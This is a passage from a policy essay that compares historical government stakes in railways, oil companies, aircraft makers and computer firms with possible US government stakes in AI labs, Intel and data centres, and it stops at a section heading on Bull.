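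This argument fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. Chip factories and power stations can take many years to pay for themselves, and the public money that became the Intel stake was meant largely for factories. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so their buyers have to recover the cost quickly whether or not the state helps. Compute also does not need the single national operator that the Prussian cabinet thought railways needed. Data centres can serve customers without coordinating with each other, although a state that wanted one very large training run might still want to combine them.

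Lewis and Offer also argue that investors lose bargaining power once their money is tied up in a settled technology. Railway owners could not move their track when a government cut their rates or offered a low price for the railway. The owners of an American data centre are in a similar position, but a lab's researchers can resign, and the lab can put its next data centre in another country. The railway cases are therefore better evidence of what a state could do to the owners of compute than to a lab.

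Railway technology changed slowly enough for a government to take decades to buy a railway and still get something useful. Prussia made its big purchases 37 years after its first guarantees, but a frontier model can lose most of its value within months. Bogart also found that railway networks grew more slowly after large nationalizations. A similar slowdown would matter more in AI, where a lab could soon fall behind its competitors.

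Fast technical change can also be an argument for state control. The Prussian cabinet complained that railway technology kept changing faster than the laws meant to govern it, and concluded that the state should run the railways itself. AI is changing much faster than railways did in the 1870s, so officials whose rules are always out of date could reach the same conclusion about the labs.

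## What happened when states took stakes in oil companies?

Oil companies are a better test than railways of what happens after a state buys shares, because several governments bought part of an oil company before deciding what to do about the rest. Britain and France held their shares for decades and then sold them. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait went from their first shares to full ownership within a few years. Besides the difference in the size of their stakes, Britain and France were investing in domestic companies, while the two Gulf states were buying out foreign owners.

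### Britain buys Anglo-Persian

In 1913 the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, had the rights to look for oil in three-quarters of Persia and was close to bankruptcy. Its refinery had opened three years late and its development costs had more than doubled, according to *Petroleum, Politics, and Persuasion* (Henry 2021). Royal Dutch Shell offered to buy it. The chairman, Charles Greenway, wanted to stay independent, so he warned the British government that Shell was 60 per cent Dutch and that Germany could put pressure on the Netherlands.

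The Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil at the time, and its demand for fuel oil grew from 1,200 tons in 1902 to 277,850 in 1912. In July 1913 Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, told Parliament that the department's "ultimate policy" was to own and produce its own oil. Until then it would rely on supply contracts lasting about five years. Henry concludes that the government justified its investment by citing the navy's needs, but that the company's search for capital came first.

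In July 1914 Parliament approved the purchase of £2.2 million of shares and debentures, which gave the government about 51 per cent of the company. The Admiralty also got a long-term fuel contract. Since the state now held a majority, this was nationalization in the strict sense, but the government did not set out to run the company. It appointed two directors who could veto any decision of the board, as The Spectator (1914) reported. In a letter that the government kept private until 1929, when Hansard (1929), the record of parliamentary debates, printed it, the Treasury promised to use the veto only on general policy, such as:

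- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the business or a change in its status
- new exploitation and the sites of wells
- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually long contracts that might endanger the navy's supply

The Treasury said it would interfere in commercial matters no more than these aims required, but refused to make that promise binding. The veto over a sale served roughly the same purpose as the Intel warrant, which makes it expensive for Intel to part with its foundry. In other respects, Britain had far more formal power over Anglo-Persian than the US government has over Intel.

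### A majority owner that stayed out of the business

Britain made little use of that power. In 1929, when some people wanted the government to make Anglo-Persian cut petrol prices, the prime minister cited the 1914 letter and declined.

A harder test came in October 1973, when Arab producers cut their exports. Prime Minister Edward Heath called the chairmen of BP and Shell to his country residence and insisted that they keep Britain fully supplied. Petrini (2016), in *Oil*, describes the conversation as stormy. According to the journalist Anthony Sampson, Heath reminded BP's chairman, Sir Eric Drake, that the government owned half of the company. Drake answered that he would obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should go short. Both companies feared that countries they treated unfairly would expropriate them.

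A written order would have made Heath responsible for shortages in friendly countries. He still had to choose whether to give one even though the British state owned half of BP, and he faced much the same choice with Shell, in which the state had no stake. An American lab that sells its models around the world could make Drake's argument to a president whose government owned part of the lab.

The British state already owned most of BP in the 1970s, but when ministers wanted a state oil company for the North Sea, they set up a new one, the British National Oil Corporation. Energy Voice reports that the new company planned to take control of BP's North Sea assets, with the support of the energy secretary, Tony Benn, until the government stopped it. So the most serious threat to BP's independence came from another state company rather than from the government's directors on BP's board. A US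 government that wanted to build AGI might also prefer a new organization designed and staffed for that purpose over a lab in which it owned shares.

Britain eventually sold because it needed money. Its holding had grown when the Bank of England acquired Burmah Oil's BP shares. In January 1977 a minister promised that the state would not go below 51 per cent, according to Hansard (1977). A sale that June, part of a rescue package from the International Monetary Fund, reduced the holding to 51 per cent and raised about £560 million. In 1979 a new Conservative government sold another 5 per cent of the company, which left the state with about 46 per cent, and announced that it did not intend to sell any more, according to Hansard (1979). The 51 per cent promise had lasted less than three years, whereas the Treasury's non-binding promise about the veto had shaped policy for more than 60. The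 government sold more shares in 1983 and the rest in 1987.

Stock markets crashed just before the final sale of BP shares, and Kuwait's investment office bought more than a fifth of the company before British regulators made it sell about half of that stake. DeSmog's *How Lawson Sold BP* (2014) describes this as an Arab state almost getting control, which somewhat overstates the power of a fifth of the votes. Still, selling to many buyers at once, as Washington must do with its Intel shares, does not by itself stop another government from buying up the shares afterwards.

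### France and the golden share

France held a minority stake in the Compagnie Française des Pétroles, later Total, from around 1930 until the 1990s and never took a majority. Like Britain, France created separate state oil companies when it wanted more control, and these became Elf-Aquitaine, which Total later bought.

*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) reports that France gave up its majority of Elf in the mid-1990s but kept a golden share until 2003. It lists two similar cases, Italy from 1998 and Britain from 1983 to 1985. In all three countries, the golden share let the government keep a veto while it sold its majority. The US government took its golden share in U.S. Steel without having owned any of the company before, so the oil cases provide little evidence about whether a new golden share leads to more state ownership.

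### From a quarter of Aramco to all of it

Four American oil companies owned Aramco, which produced Saudi Arabia's oil. Since 1950 the Saudi government had taken half of Aramco's profits through an income tax. In the late 1960s its oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, proposed "participation", in which the government would buy part of the business instead of nationalizing it. In 1969 he said this would create a bond that was "indissoluble, like a Catholic marriage", according to *The Seven Sisters*, Sampson's history of the big oil companies. The US Commerce Department soon estimated that oil companies in the Middle East earned 79 per cent a year on their net assets, which gave the producing countries another argument for a larger share.

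The companies agreed to participation in October 1972. The agreement worked as follows:

1. From January 1973 a host government could own 25 per cent of the oil-producing operations on its territory.
2. It would pay the companies the book value of the wells and equipment, adjusted for inflation, and nothing for the oil still underground.
3. It would receive its share of the oil, but the companies would buy most of this back in the early years, because the governments had few customers of their own.
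4. The government's share would rise by 5 percentage points a year from 1978 to 1981 and by 6 points in 1982, to reach 51 per cent.

Resources' *International Oil*, an account from the time, describes the agreement as the last in a series that increased the governments' revenue. Their income per barrel in the Persian Gulf had already risen from 86 cents in 1970 to $1.24 in 1971.

The timetable lasted about a year. Oil prices soared after the embargo of October 1973, and the revenue of governments in OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, rose from $22.7 billion in 1973 to $112 billion in 1974, according to Time's *Faisal and Oil Driving Toward a New World Order*. Kuwait, whose parliament had refused to ratify the 25 per cent deal, took 60 per cent in 1974 and the rest in 1975. Saudi Arabia also took 60 per cent of Aramco in 1974 and owned all of it by 1980, when the agreement would have given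 it 40 per cent.

The first stake probably made the Saudi takeover easier. By signing the agreement, the companies had accepted that the state would eventually hold a majority and had settled how to value the assets, so the two sides only had to negotiate how quickly it would happen. But other governments nationalized without this step. Iraq took over its main foreign oil company in June 1972, before the agreement existed, and Venezuela took over its oil industry in 1976 without first buying a minority stake. Given how high oil prices were in 1974, Saudi Arabia might well have done the same.

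The participation deal may also have reduced the penalty for nationalizing elsewhere. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon* of October 1972, the companies were anxious to keep their dispute with Iraq quiet while the agreement took effect. They put off suing the buyers of Iraq's nationalized oil, which weakened their main means of punishing nationalization.

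### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon had described this kind of reversal, which became known as the "obsolescing bargain", in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A company has the stronger position before it invests, because it can take its money and skills to another country, but the government has the stronger position afterward.

In a made-up example, an oilfield costs $10 billion to develop, then brings in $3 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. To get a company to drill, the government must let it keep enough of the $2 billion annual profit to recover its $10 billion. Once the wells are working, the company is better off pumping than leaving as long as it keeps anything above its $1 billion running costs, so the government can demand nearly all of the profit. The risk of finding no oil has also passed by then, so terms that once seemed fair start to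 look generous. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) points out that this problem is particularly severe in oil and gas because companies sink such large sums into wells.

Besides money, the government needs people who can run the oil field, and the company tends to train them. Frank Jungers, who led Aramco in the 1970s, called the development of its Saudi staff "my major accomplishment", according to Aramco's own history. This training also made the Saudi government less dependent on the Americans each year. Even so, the former owners kept supplying services and buying much of the oil after the takeover.

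A shareholding can help the state learn faster if it comes with board seats, because directors see costs, contracts and technical plans. The Intel shares come with no board seats.

### When governments nationalize oil

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) is the most direct statistical test of these ideas. It covers 1960 to 2006, and an earlier version counted 73 nationalizations up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s. The paper found that governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was high compared with its long-run trend, and when political institutions put few limits on the leader. Both results held in comparisons of the same country at different times.

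A government could tax an oil company's extra profits and leave an efficient operator in place, but sometimes it seizes the company instead. VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism* explains that the government is both a party to the tax contract and its enforcer. The company's only protection is the government's interest in future revenue, along with any checks that make the government look that far ahead. When prices spike, the money available now can outweigh the future losses from running the field badly.

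The size of the price effect is uncertain, though its direction is much more certain. In the study's estimates, as reprinted by Mahdavi, a one-unit rise in the price measure multiplies the odds of nationalization by only 1.038. When Mahdavi analysed the team's data with a different model, the figure was about 5.6.

Mahdavi's main analysis used a different outcome, the creation of an oil company in which the state holds a majority stake. It covered 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005.

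| Factor | Change in the odds when the factor rises by one standard deviation | Modelled chance of nationalization in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price relative to its trend | 60% higher | About 1% at the average price, 4% at three standard deviations above it |
| Democracy | 43% lower | 3% in a full autocracy, under 1% in a full democracy |
| OPEC membership | Not a scale | About 1% for non-members, just under 5% for members |
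| Nationalizations in other countries the year before | 33% higher | None reported |

The result for democracy is less firm than the one for price. It is clear in Mahdavi's own data, but not when the same model uses the nationalizations that Guriev and colleagues counted. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen 2010) also predicts that in countries with little political competition, an increase in competition at first makes expropriation more likely.

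The model's estimate of the risk of nationalization in the United States peaked at 10 per cent in 1974, but the country never nationalized its oil industry. This is only weak evidence against the model, because an event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

Mahdavi's model doesn't include earlier minority shareholdings, so it can't show whether they make nationalization more likely. It does suggest that other factors have strong effects, which could outweigh any effect of shareholdings. Between 1973 and 1974, the modelled risk of nationalization rose from about 9 to 34 per cent in Gabon and from 35 to 62 per cent in Qatar, and the higher oil price accounted for much of the increase.

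### Imitation and a fair share

Governments also copied each other. In Mahdavi's data, the effect is strongest among neighbouring countries and mostly fades after two years. One explanation is that each takeover makes foreign retaliation against the next country less likely, as the companies' caution over Iraq suggests. Another is that leaders nationalize when they see others getting better deals, as Mahdavi argued in a talk for ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University.

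Iran and Saudi Arabia are the clearest comparison. Between 1943 and 1951 Iran received about 27 per cent of the revenue from its oil and Saudi Arabia about 62 per cent. The Iranian concession belonged to Anglo-Persian, by then called Anglo-Iranian, of which Britain was a restrained majority owner. The British side refused to discuss an equal split. Iran thought it was being cheated and nationalized the company's operations in 1951, so the company lost its main oilfields. Aramco's owners had accepted an equal split with Saudi Arabia in 1950, and they kept control for more than two decades.

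The Saudi deal of 1950 supports Kalash's idea that companies can protect themselves politically by sharing their profits. But the companies shared them through a tax rather than by giving the state shares, and the arrangement did not survive the price rise of 1973. The participation agreement, which did give the state shares, protected the companies for only about a year.

In *Power Grab* (2020), Mahdavi adds that leaders nationalize partly to stay in office, and finds that nationalization increases both the state's revenue and their chances of staying. *Petro-friends* (Lee 2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that foreign ownership of oil helps leaders stay in office. The political benefit of nationalization is therefore disputed, but Mahdavi and Guriev's team both find that a high oil price makes it more likely that a state will nationalize.

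### Which AI companies resemble Aramco, and which BP?

Intel is the closest match for Anglo-Persian. Each was a domestic company that needed capital and made something the armed forces wanted, and each government acquired shares without trying to run the business. OpenAI resembles Anglo-Persian in one way, which is that its chief executive, like Greenway, approached the government and offered it part of the company. Britain's experience suggests that Washington could accept 5 per cent of each lab and hold the shares for a long time without directing research.

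The better matches for Aramco are foreign-owned plants that their owners cannot move. Examples are TSMC's factories in Arizona, where the United States is the host government, and the data centres that American companies build in the Gulf states, where the American companies would be at risk. In both cases the host's bargaining power should grow as the owner spends more on construction. But a host that seized a chip factory would still need engineers, software and replacement parts from abroad, which gives TSMC more protection than Aramco's owners had.

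American labs don't fit the Aramco pattern well. A government that takes over a foreign company can tell its citizens that it is recovering their property from outsiders, and the shareholders who lose money mostly can't vote in its elections. The owners of Anthropic and OpenAI include many American voters and pension funds, and they can sue in courts that have ruled against presidents. Those courts also make taxes more dependable than they were in the countries Guriev and colleagues studied, so Washington could take a share of AI profits without owning the companies.

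The price effect could still matter for the labs. Officials who thought a lab was a year away from AGI might see it as more valuable to seize than any company before it, and care much less about how well private owners would run it in ten years.

A lab's know-how is probably also harder to acquire than an oil company's. Saudi Arabia bought its first shares in Aramco 40 years after granting the concession, and drilling methods changed slowly enough for Saudi staff to master them in that time. At a frontier lab, methods that officials learned this year might be out of date next year. The obsolescing bargain depends on the government no longer needing anything from the company, but it would still need a lab that keeps producing better models.

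Unlike the Saudis of the 1930s, the US government already has many of the people with the relevant skills among its citizens. But it would have to keep investing in research after taking control. Governments that run their oil companies directly tend to pump too much and spend too little on exploration and new technology, according to a discussion of Mahdavi's book in Texas National Security Review (2021). A state-run lab would make the same mistake if it used its computing power to run today's model instead of training the next one.

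## What happened when states took stakes in aircraft makers?

An aircraft maker, like an AI lab, depends on designing the next model well, and its own government is often its most important customer. France bought a minority stake in Dassault and soon turned it into a majority of the votes, but left the founder's family in charge. Britain took over Rolls-Royce's engine business and the companies that became British Aerospace without first owning shares in them. During the Second World War, the US government paid for most of the new aircraft factories and let private companies run them.

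### Dassault and the double vote

The French state had a lot of power over Dassault before it owned any shares. In 1965 the armed forces minister told the state-owned Sud-Aviation to stick to transport aircraft, helicopters and missiles, which left combat aircraft to Dassault. In 1967 the government asked the founder, Marcel Dassault, to buy another manufacturer, Breguet, and he did. An embargo in 1969 ended Dassault's sales of combat aircraft to Israel. According to Dassault Aviation's *1965-1986*, the state also defined what each military aircraft had to do, paid part of the design costs and controlled the hourly rate the company charged.

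In 1977 Prime Minister Raymond Barre announced that the French state would take a minority stake in Dassault, and the state received the shares in 1979. It paid by cancelling advances and royalties that Dassault owed, according to *Les faiblesses de l’État actionnaire d’entreprises industrielles de défense* (2013), a report by France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes. The government wanted enough votes to block major decisions, and it wanted Dassault to coordinate more closely with the state-owned manufacturer Aérospatiale.

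The Socialist François Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981, and the left's joint programme had called for nationalizing Dassault. That October a Dassault family company donated another 26 per cent of the shares to the state. The state then had 45.76 per cent of the shares but 54.72 per cent of the votes, because some of its shares carried two votes each.

For every 100 shares, the state had 45.76 and everyone else had 54.24. The auditors' figures imply that about 19.8 of the state's shares counted double and that nobody else's did:

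State's share of the votes = (45.76 + 19.8) ÷ (100 + 19.8) = 54.7 per cent

The state held 45.76 per cent of the shares and others held 54.24 per cent, so double votes on as little as 8.5 per cent of the shares would have been enough to give it a majority. The double-vote shares were probably those it acquired in 1979. Dassault Aviation puts that first stake at 20 per cent, which fits both the 19.8 per cent figure and the total after the later gift of 26 per cent. The Cour des comptes puts it at 35 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a gift of that size.

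If an owner's shares carry two votes each and everyone else's carry one, the owner needs just over a third of the shares for a majority of the votes. With ten votes a share, which some technology founders have, just over 9 per cent is enough, and a 5 per cent stake would carry about 34 per cent of the votes. The effect of giving Washington 5 per cent of each lab would therefore depend heavily on the class of shares.

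### A majority that France did not use

When the government took its voting majority in October 1981, it also agreed orally to limit its own power. The state and the private shareholders would have equal numbers on the board, and a private chairman would have the casting vote, so the private side could block the state there despite the state's majority of shareholder votes.

The state soon gave up its majority as well, by splitting its shares between itself and a state holding company, Sogepa. In March 1993 Sogepa had 45.75 per cent of the votes and the state had 8.97 per cent directly. They avoided signing a shareholders' agreement so that they would not count as a single majority owner. After Marcel Dassault died in 1986, the board chose his son Serge as the next chairman.

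The family seems to have given the state shares for free in order to stay in control. Mitterrand's government could tell its voters that it had a majority, and the family kept the chairmanship. This fits Kalash's idea that giving the state shares can be political insurance, although the family gave up far more than the 1 to 5 per cent that Kalash has in mind.

In 1998 the government agreed to transfer all its shares to Aérospatiale, after what Moxon, a Flight International reporter, describes as months of difficult negotiations with Serge Dassault over the double votes. The shares later passed to EADS, the European group now called Airbus. By June 2026 the Dassault family's holding company had 66.86 per cent of the shares and 80.40 per cent of the votes, according to Dassault Aviation's *Shareholding Structure and Organization Chart*.

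The 1979 stake made the 1981 deal easier, since the 26 per cent of shares in that deal would have left the state well short of a majority on their own. But the earlier stake does not explain why the government wanted a majority. The left had agreed its joint programme in 1972, five years before Barre, a centre-right prime minister, announced the first purchase. Without the 1979 stake, Mitterrand's government could have tried to nationalize Dassault by law.

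French experience also shows that ownership sometimes gives a state little control over a company. The state owned almost all of SNPE, an explosives maker, and wanted to merge SNPE's rocket-propellant business with that of Safran, another defence company. The plan dated from 1998, but SNPE's chairman and board resisted it for years. The government removed the chairman in November 2008, and the merger still took until 2011. The Cour des comptes explains that directors must by law act in the interest of the company, even if the state appointed them.

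Merging two companies is particularly awkward for a state that owns part of both. Conflict-of-interest rules stop the French state's representatives on each board from voting on a deal between the two companies. American law is different, but if the government held shares in several labs and wanted to merge them, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, it could easily face lawsuits from other shareholders over the same kind of conflict.

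### Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace

Rolls-Royce failed because of one contract, to develop a new engine, the RB211, for the TriStar airliner of the American company Lockheed. Development costs came to nearly double the original estimates, according to Not Ltd's *Rolls-Royce’s 1970s rescue offers a blueprint for British Steel’s survival*. By the end of 1970 Rolls-Royce had run out of cash. It had about 80,000 employees, and aircraft engines made up more than 80 per cent of its operations, according to a research summary from EBSCO.

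Edward Heath's Conservative government disliked state intervention in industry, but on 4 February 1971 it announced that it would nationalize Rolls-Royce (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Rolls-Royce nationalisation announced*). The *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971* (UK Parliament, 1971) became law 13 days later. The responsible minister said the government would buy the assets essential to national defence, joint programmes with other countries, and the air forces and airlines that used the company's engines (Hansard, 1971).

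The government bought those assets from the receiver, who was managing the failed company for its creditors. It did not need the old company's shares, so already owning some would hardly have helped. In the formula for the net gain from a takeover, bankruptcy had lowered both the price of the business and the political cost of buying it, because the alternative was to let it close. The US government could similarly buy a bankrupt lab's chips and model weights from its creditors.

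The state then avoided interfering in Rolls-Royce. In 1974 it said that, as sole shareholder, it did not intend to concern itself with the company's "day-to-day running" (Hansard, 1974). It still owned the whole company in December 1981 (Hansard, 1981), but by December 1987 it had sold Rolls-Royce and kept a golden share (Hansard, *golden shares*, 1987).

The British government created British Aerospace to keep an election promise, not to rescue a bankrupt company. WordDisk's *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* reports that the Labour Party promised to nationalize the aircraft industry in its February 1974 manifesto and announced its plan that July, over the companies' opposition. The new corporation combined four companies on 29 April 1977, according to BAE Systems' *British Aerospace*. Nationalization took 33 months from the announcement, while the Rolls-Royce law took less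 than two weeks. For a government that expected AGI within a year or two, the slower timetable would be too long, unless an emergency persuaded its opponents to give way.

Of the aircraft cases, British Aerospace comes closest to Aschenbrenner's merger of the labs, but the state did not own it for long. A Conservative government sold 51.6 per cent of the company in February 1981 and the other 48.4 per cent in May 1985, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Aerospace plc*. The government kept a golden share to protect two rules in the company's articles: foreigners could hold no more than 15 per cent of the voting shares, and the directors had to be British (Hansard, 1985).

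For four years, the British state held a large minority stake in an aircraft maker because it was giving up ownership of the company. Including stakes of this kind when using minority stakes to predict nationalization will make nationalization look rarer than it is after a new purchase.

### Lockheed's loan guarantee

The TriStar also endangered Lockheed, which was having trouble with its Defense Department contracts as well. TIME's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* called Lockheed the nation's biggest defence contractor. In August 1971 Congress passed the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act, which let the government guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans. A board made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission ran the programme, according to the U.S. Code (2010).

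The government got no shares, but it got some control. Lockheed considered a longer-range TriStar that would have needed another $70 million to $100 million, and it needed approval from the board and the banks to go ahead, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977) reports that Lockheed also pledged company assets as security and that the banks agreed to rank behind the government's claim.

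Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in September 1974. The guarantee ended in October 1977, when 24 banks agreed to lend without it. *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978) reports that the programme had a net gain of about $30.5 million, mostly from fees.

The same airliner had helped push two large defence suppliers into trouble in the same year, and both governments were wary of nationalization. Rolls-Royce was already in receivership, so a guarantee would have come too late, but banks would still lend to Lockheed if someone else took the risk. The United States also had other aircraft makers, although losing Lockheed would have been costly.

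Lockheed's case suggests what might happen to a lab that couldn't pay for the compute it had ordered. On Lockheed's terms, the government would not get board seats, as it does in jhallard's scenario, but the lab might need the government's permission for its next large training run. That would give the government more influence over research than its Intel shares do. The influence would end when the lab repaid the loans, whereas a shareholding lasts until the government sells it.

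### The Defense Plant Corporation

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the United States to produce 50,000 military aircraft a year. American companies had built only about 30,000 planes of all kinds between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939. The manufacturers did not want to pay for factories that might have no orders after a few years. Curtiss-Wright even turned down a government loan for the full cost of an engine plant that it would have kept after the war, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*.

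Disputes over taxes and profits also slowed contracting. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 of them, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history.

Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the government's main lending agency, suggested that if the government was paying for the factories, it should own them. From August 1940 the agency's new subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, did this on a huge scale. When the armed forces asked for a plant, the corporation paid for the building and machinery and kept the title. A private company leased the plant for a small rent and ran it. *Forging the Sword* (Shiman and Webster 1997) explains that the lease let the company buy the plant after the war for its construction cost minus depreciation. The government took the risk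 that nobody would need the factory in peacetime, and the company was responsible for running it efficiently.

The corporation spent $9.2 billion on more than 2,300 facilities. By the end of the war it owned 10 to 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity, and its investments accounted for 71 per cent of aircraft and aircraft engine production. The government as a whole provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

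The government learned little about the factories by owning them. Auditors found that the corporation did not receive current reports of what its plants were making and selling. The government controlled production mainly by buying goods and issuing wartime orders. In early 1942, for example, the War Production Board stopped the car companies from making passenger cars, although the state did not own those companies.

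In 1940 Senator Robert Taft warned that the government could use its new powers to enter almost any business, and that the corporation would permanently escape the control of Congress. DeHaven gives a similar warning about the Intel precedent. Taft was mostly wrong about the factories. After Japan's surrender the government hurried to sell them, often for a fraction of their cost. It helped that the leases had included a way out from the start. Hillman sees little planning for the sale of today's stakes.

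Washington withdrew only partly. By 1948 it had sold 234 plants on the condition that the new owners could return them to war production within 120 days. It still owned 288 in June 1954, partly because many ammunition and aircraft plants had no obvious civilian buyer. It sold more than 50 of these government-owned, contractor-operated plants between 1973 and 1982, according to a GAO report. In Marietta, Georgia, Lockheed Martin still runs a factory that made B-29 bombers during the war, and the government owns 82 per cent of the land, according to ALC Press' *Air Force plants by name*.

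### Would government data centres work the same way?

*Public Factories* (2026), a law article, proposes bringing this model back through government-owned production of important goods in short supply. The AI equivalent would be a data centre that the government owned and a lab operated.

The government paid for aircraft factories during the war mainly because private companies refused to build them at their own risk. That reason doesn't apply in 2026, when companies are raising hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. The government might still have to pay if investors lost confidence in AI, or if it wanted a secure site that no commercial customer would use.

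A government that owned compute would also own something that loses value faster than an aircraft plant. Wartime aircraft assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, and some were still making aircraft decades later. AI chips are out of date within a few years. At the end of a lease, a lab might well buy the building and its power connection and leave the government with the old chips.

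An AI lab using government compute would be more independent than the wartime aircraft makers, whose main customer, the government, often owned their factories too. A lab with millions of paying users could rent compute from a private cloud instead. But if it trained its best model in a government data centre, officials would already have the chips and perhaps physical access to the weights, neither of which a minority stake in a lab provides. Such data centres would therefore make a state-run project easier to start than the government's Intel shares do, even if the government had built them only to save the labs money.

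Mixed ownership could also cause disputes. After the war Grumman, which had made Navy fighters, began making aluminium canoes. It sometimes shaped a hull on its own machine inside a Navy-owned plant on Grumman's land, which made the costs hard to work out, according to a company history that Shiman and Webster quote. Training a model partly on public chips and partly on private ones would raise the harder question of who owned the model.

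### Which companies did the state take over?

Three features could plausibly have predicted state control: dependence on military orders, being the only major supplier, and insolvency.

| Case | Earlier state shares | Important to the military | Only major domestic supplier | Insolvent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dassault, 1981 | About 20% | Yes | Yes, for combat aircraft | No | State voting majority, private chairman |
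| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | None | Yes | Yes, for large aircraft engines | Yes | Full state ownership |
| British Aerospace, 1977 | None | Yes | No, before the merger | No | Full state ownership |
| Lockheed, 1971 | None | Yes | No | Nearly | Loan guarantee |
| US aircraft makers, 1940–45 | None | Yes | No | No | State-owned plants, private operators |

Governments got involved because the aircraft makers were militarily important. But this was true in every case, so it cannot explain why only some of the companies ended up in state ownership.

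Being the only supplier made a company harder for the government to abandon, but it also gave the company bargaining power. In 1941 Alcoa made all of the raw aluminium in the United States, and the aircraft programme needed far more. Jesse Jones, who ran the lending agency, negotiated with Alcoa personally and agreed to terms that Harold Ickes, a member of Roosevelt's cabinet, called "about the worst contract the government has ever signed". The government needed Alcoa's expertise immediately, so it paid for new plants and let Alcoa run most of them.

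The fastest takeover happened because the company was insolvent, and the government that carried it out had no enthusiasm for nationalization. Dassault and British Aerospace were solvent, and left-wing parties that had promised nationalization before they won power pushed for those takeovers. Five well-known cases are too few to estimate odds, but an earlier state shareholding mattered in only one of them, where it affected the terms of the takeover more than the decision to nationalize.

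In late 2026 the leading American labs had few of these features. Most of their customers were businesses and individuals, several labs competed for the Pentagon's work, and investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. This could change if one lab got so far ahead that the armed forces had no real alternative, or if the labs ran out of money.

Intel resembles Rolls-Royce more closely. It is the only American company with chip factories near the leading edge, and the Defense Department wants a secure domestic supply of chips. If Intel went bankrupt, the government would probably try to keep the factories open, and might buy them, even if it did not already own 9 per cent of the company. But bankruptcy looked unlikely, because Intel's shares were trading at nearly three times the price the government paid.

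## What happened when states bought into computer and chip makers?

Most governments that bought into computer and chip makers wanted a domestic supplier that could survive foreign competition, usually from the United States. Britain and Taiwan reduced their holdings over time, while France took full control of the computer maker Bull twice, 44 years apart. China has put far more money into chip companies than any of them, but it influences its AI labs mainly in other ways.

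### Britain's tenth of ICL

In March 1968 Tony Benn, then minister of technology, announced that two British computer businesses would merge to form International Computers Limited (ICL). The government would put in £17 million over five years. Of this, £3.5 million bought 10.5 per cent of the company and £13.5 million was a research grant, according to Hansard (1968). When an MP asked why ICL could not raise the money on the stock market, Benn answered that the City would not pay for research. He described the shares as research money "in effect being converted into an equity".

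The British government wanted ICL to develop a new range of computers for the 1970s that customers of both its predecessor companies could easily switch to. It also wanted a large system of the kind it planned to order itself. It appointed one director and said it would stay out of daily management, so its influence over ICL's research came mostly from the grant and the prospect of orders. With Intel, by contrast, the US government dropped the project milestones attached to its CHIPS grants when it took the shares.

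The stake grew under a later Labour government. In May 1976 the government transferred its shares to the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company, which also bought 13.9 per cent of ICL's parent company from Britain's General Electric Company for nearly £7 million (Hansard (1976)). The state then owned about a quarter of ICL. The Conservatives won the 1979 election, and the board had sold all its ICL shares by January 1980.

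The government kept favouring ICL when it bought computers. A minister said this policy was "not dependent on the public ownership of a shareholding" (Hansard (1980)). Some of those who had to buy the machines resented being told what to do, according to BCS's *ICL a British flagship*, and the computers were not always fit for purpose.

ICL lost £18.7 million in 1981. Margaret Thatcher's government guaranteed £200 million of its bank loans, much as Congress had done for Lockheed ten years earlier, and did not buy the company back. Japan's Fujitsu took control of ICL in 1990.

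### Inmos, a chipmaker the state founded

The National Enterprise Board also paid for a new chipmaker, Inmos. Richard Petritz, an American, had the idea and told the British computer designer Iann Barron that part of the company could be in Britain if Barron raised money there. Barron was already a consultant to the board, as he recalls in *Inmos and the Transputer*. The board set up Inmos in 1978 to develop microprocessors, according to *Inmos* in Grace's Guide.

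Thatcher's government disliked state ventures like the chip maker Inmos but kept funding it. The state bought £8 million of Inmos shares in 1979, £21 million in 1980, £20.5 million in 1981 and £15 million in 1983, according to Hansard (1984). Nearly nine-tenths of the money came after the Conservatives' first year in office. Ministers may have continued because a half-built chip company is worth very little. They did want the factory in south Wales, where jobs were scarce, rather than near the designers in Bristol.

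In July 1984 the government agreed to sell its 76 per cent stake in Inmos, in which it had invested £65 million, to the British company Thorn EMI for £95 million. Inmos had made a net loss of £13.8 million the year before (Hansard (1984)). The American company AT&T had also made an offer, and the Labour opposition wanted the government to keep a golden share so that Thorn EMI could not sell Inmos abroad later.

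The trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, refused. He said the government did not want such a share in Thorn EMI and could not go on controlling a company it had sold (Hansard (1984)). He argued that Thorn EMI would want to keep Inmos if it succeeded. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson, a chipmaker controlled by French and Italian state-owned groups.

Inmos comes closest of these companies to a state-funded research project. It designed the transputer, an ambitious processor for its time that was meant to work in large groups. But the founders had the idea for the company and led the technical work, while ministers mainly argued about money, jobs and who should own Inmos.

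### Bull, nationalized twice

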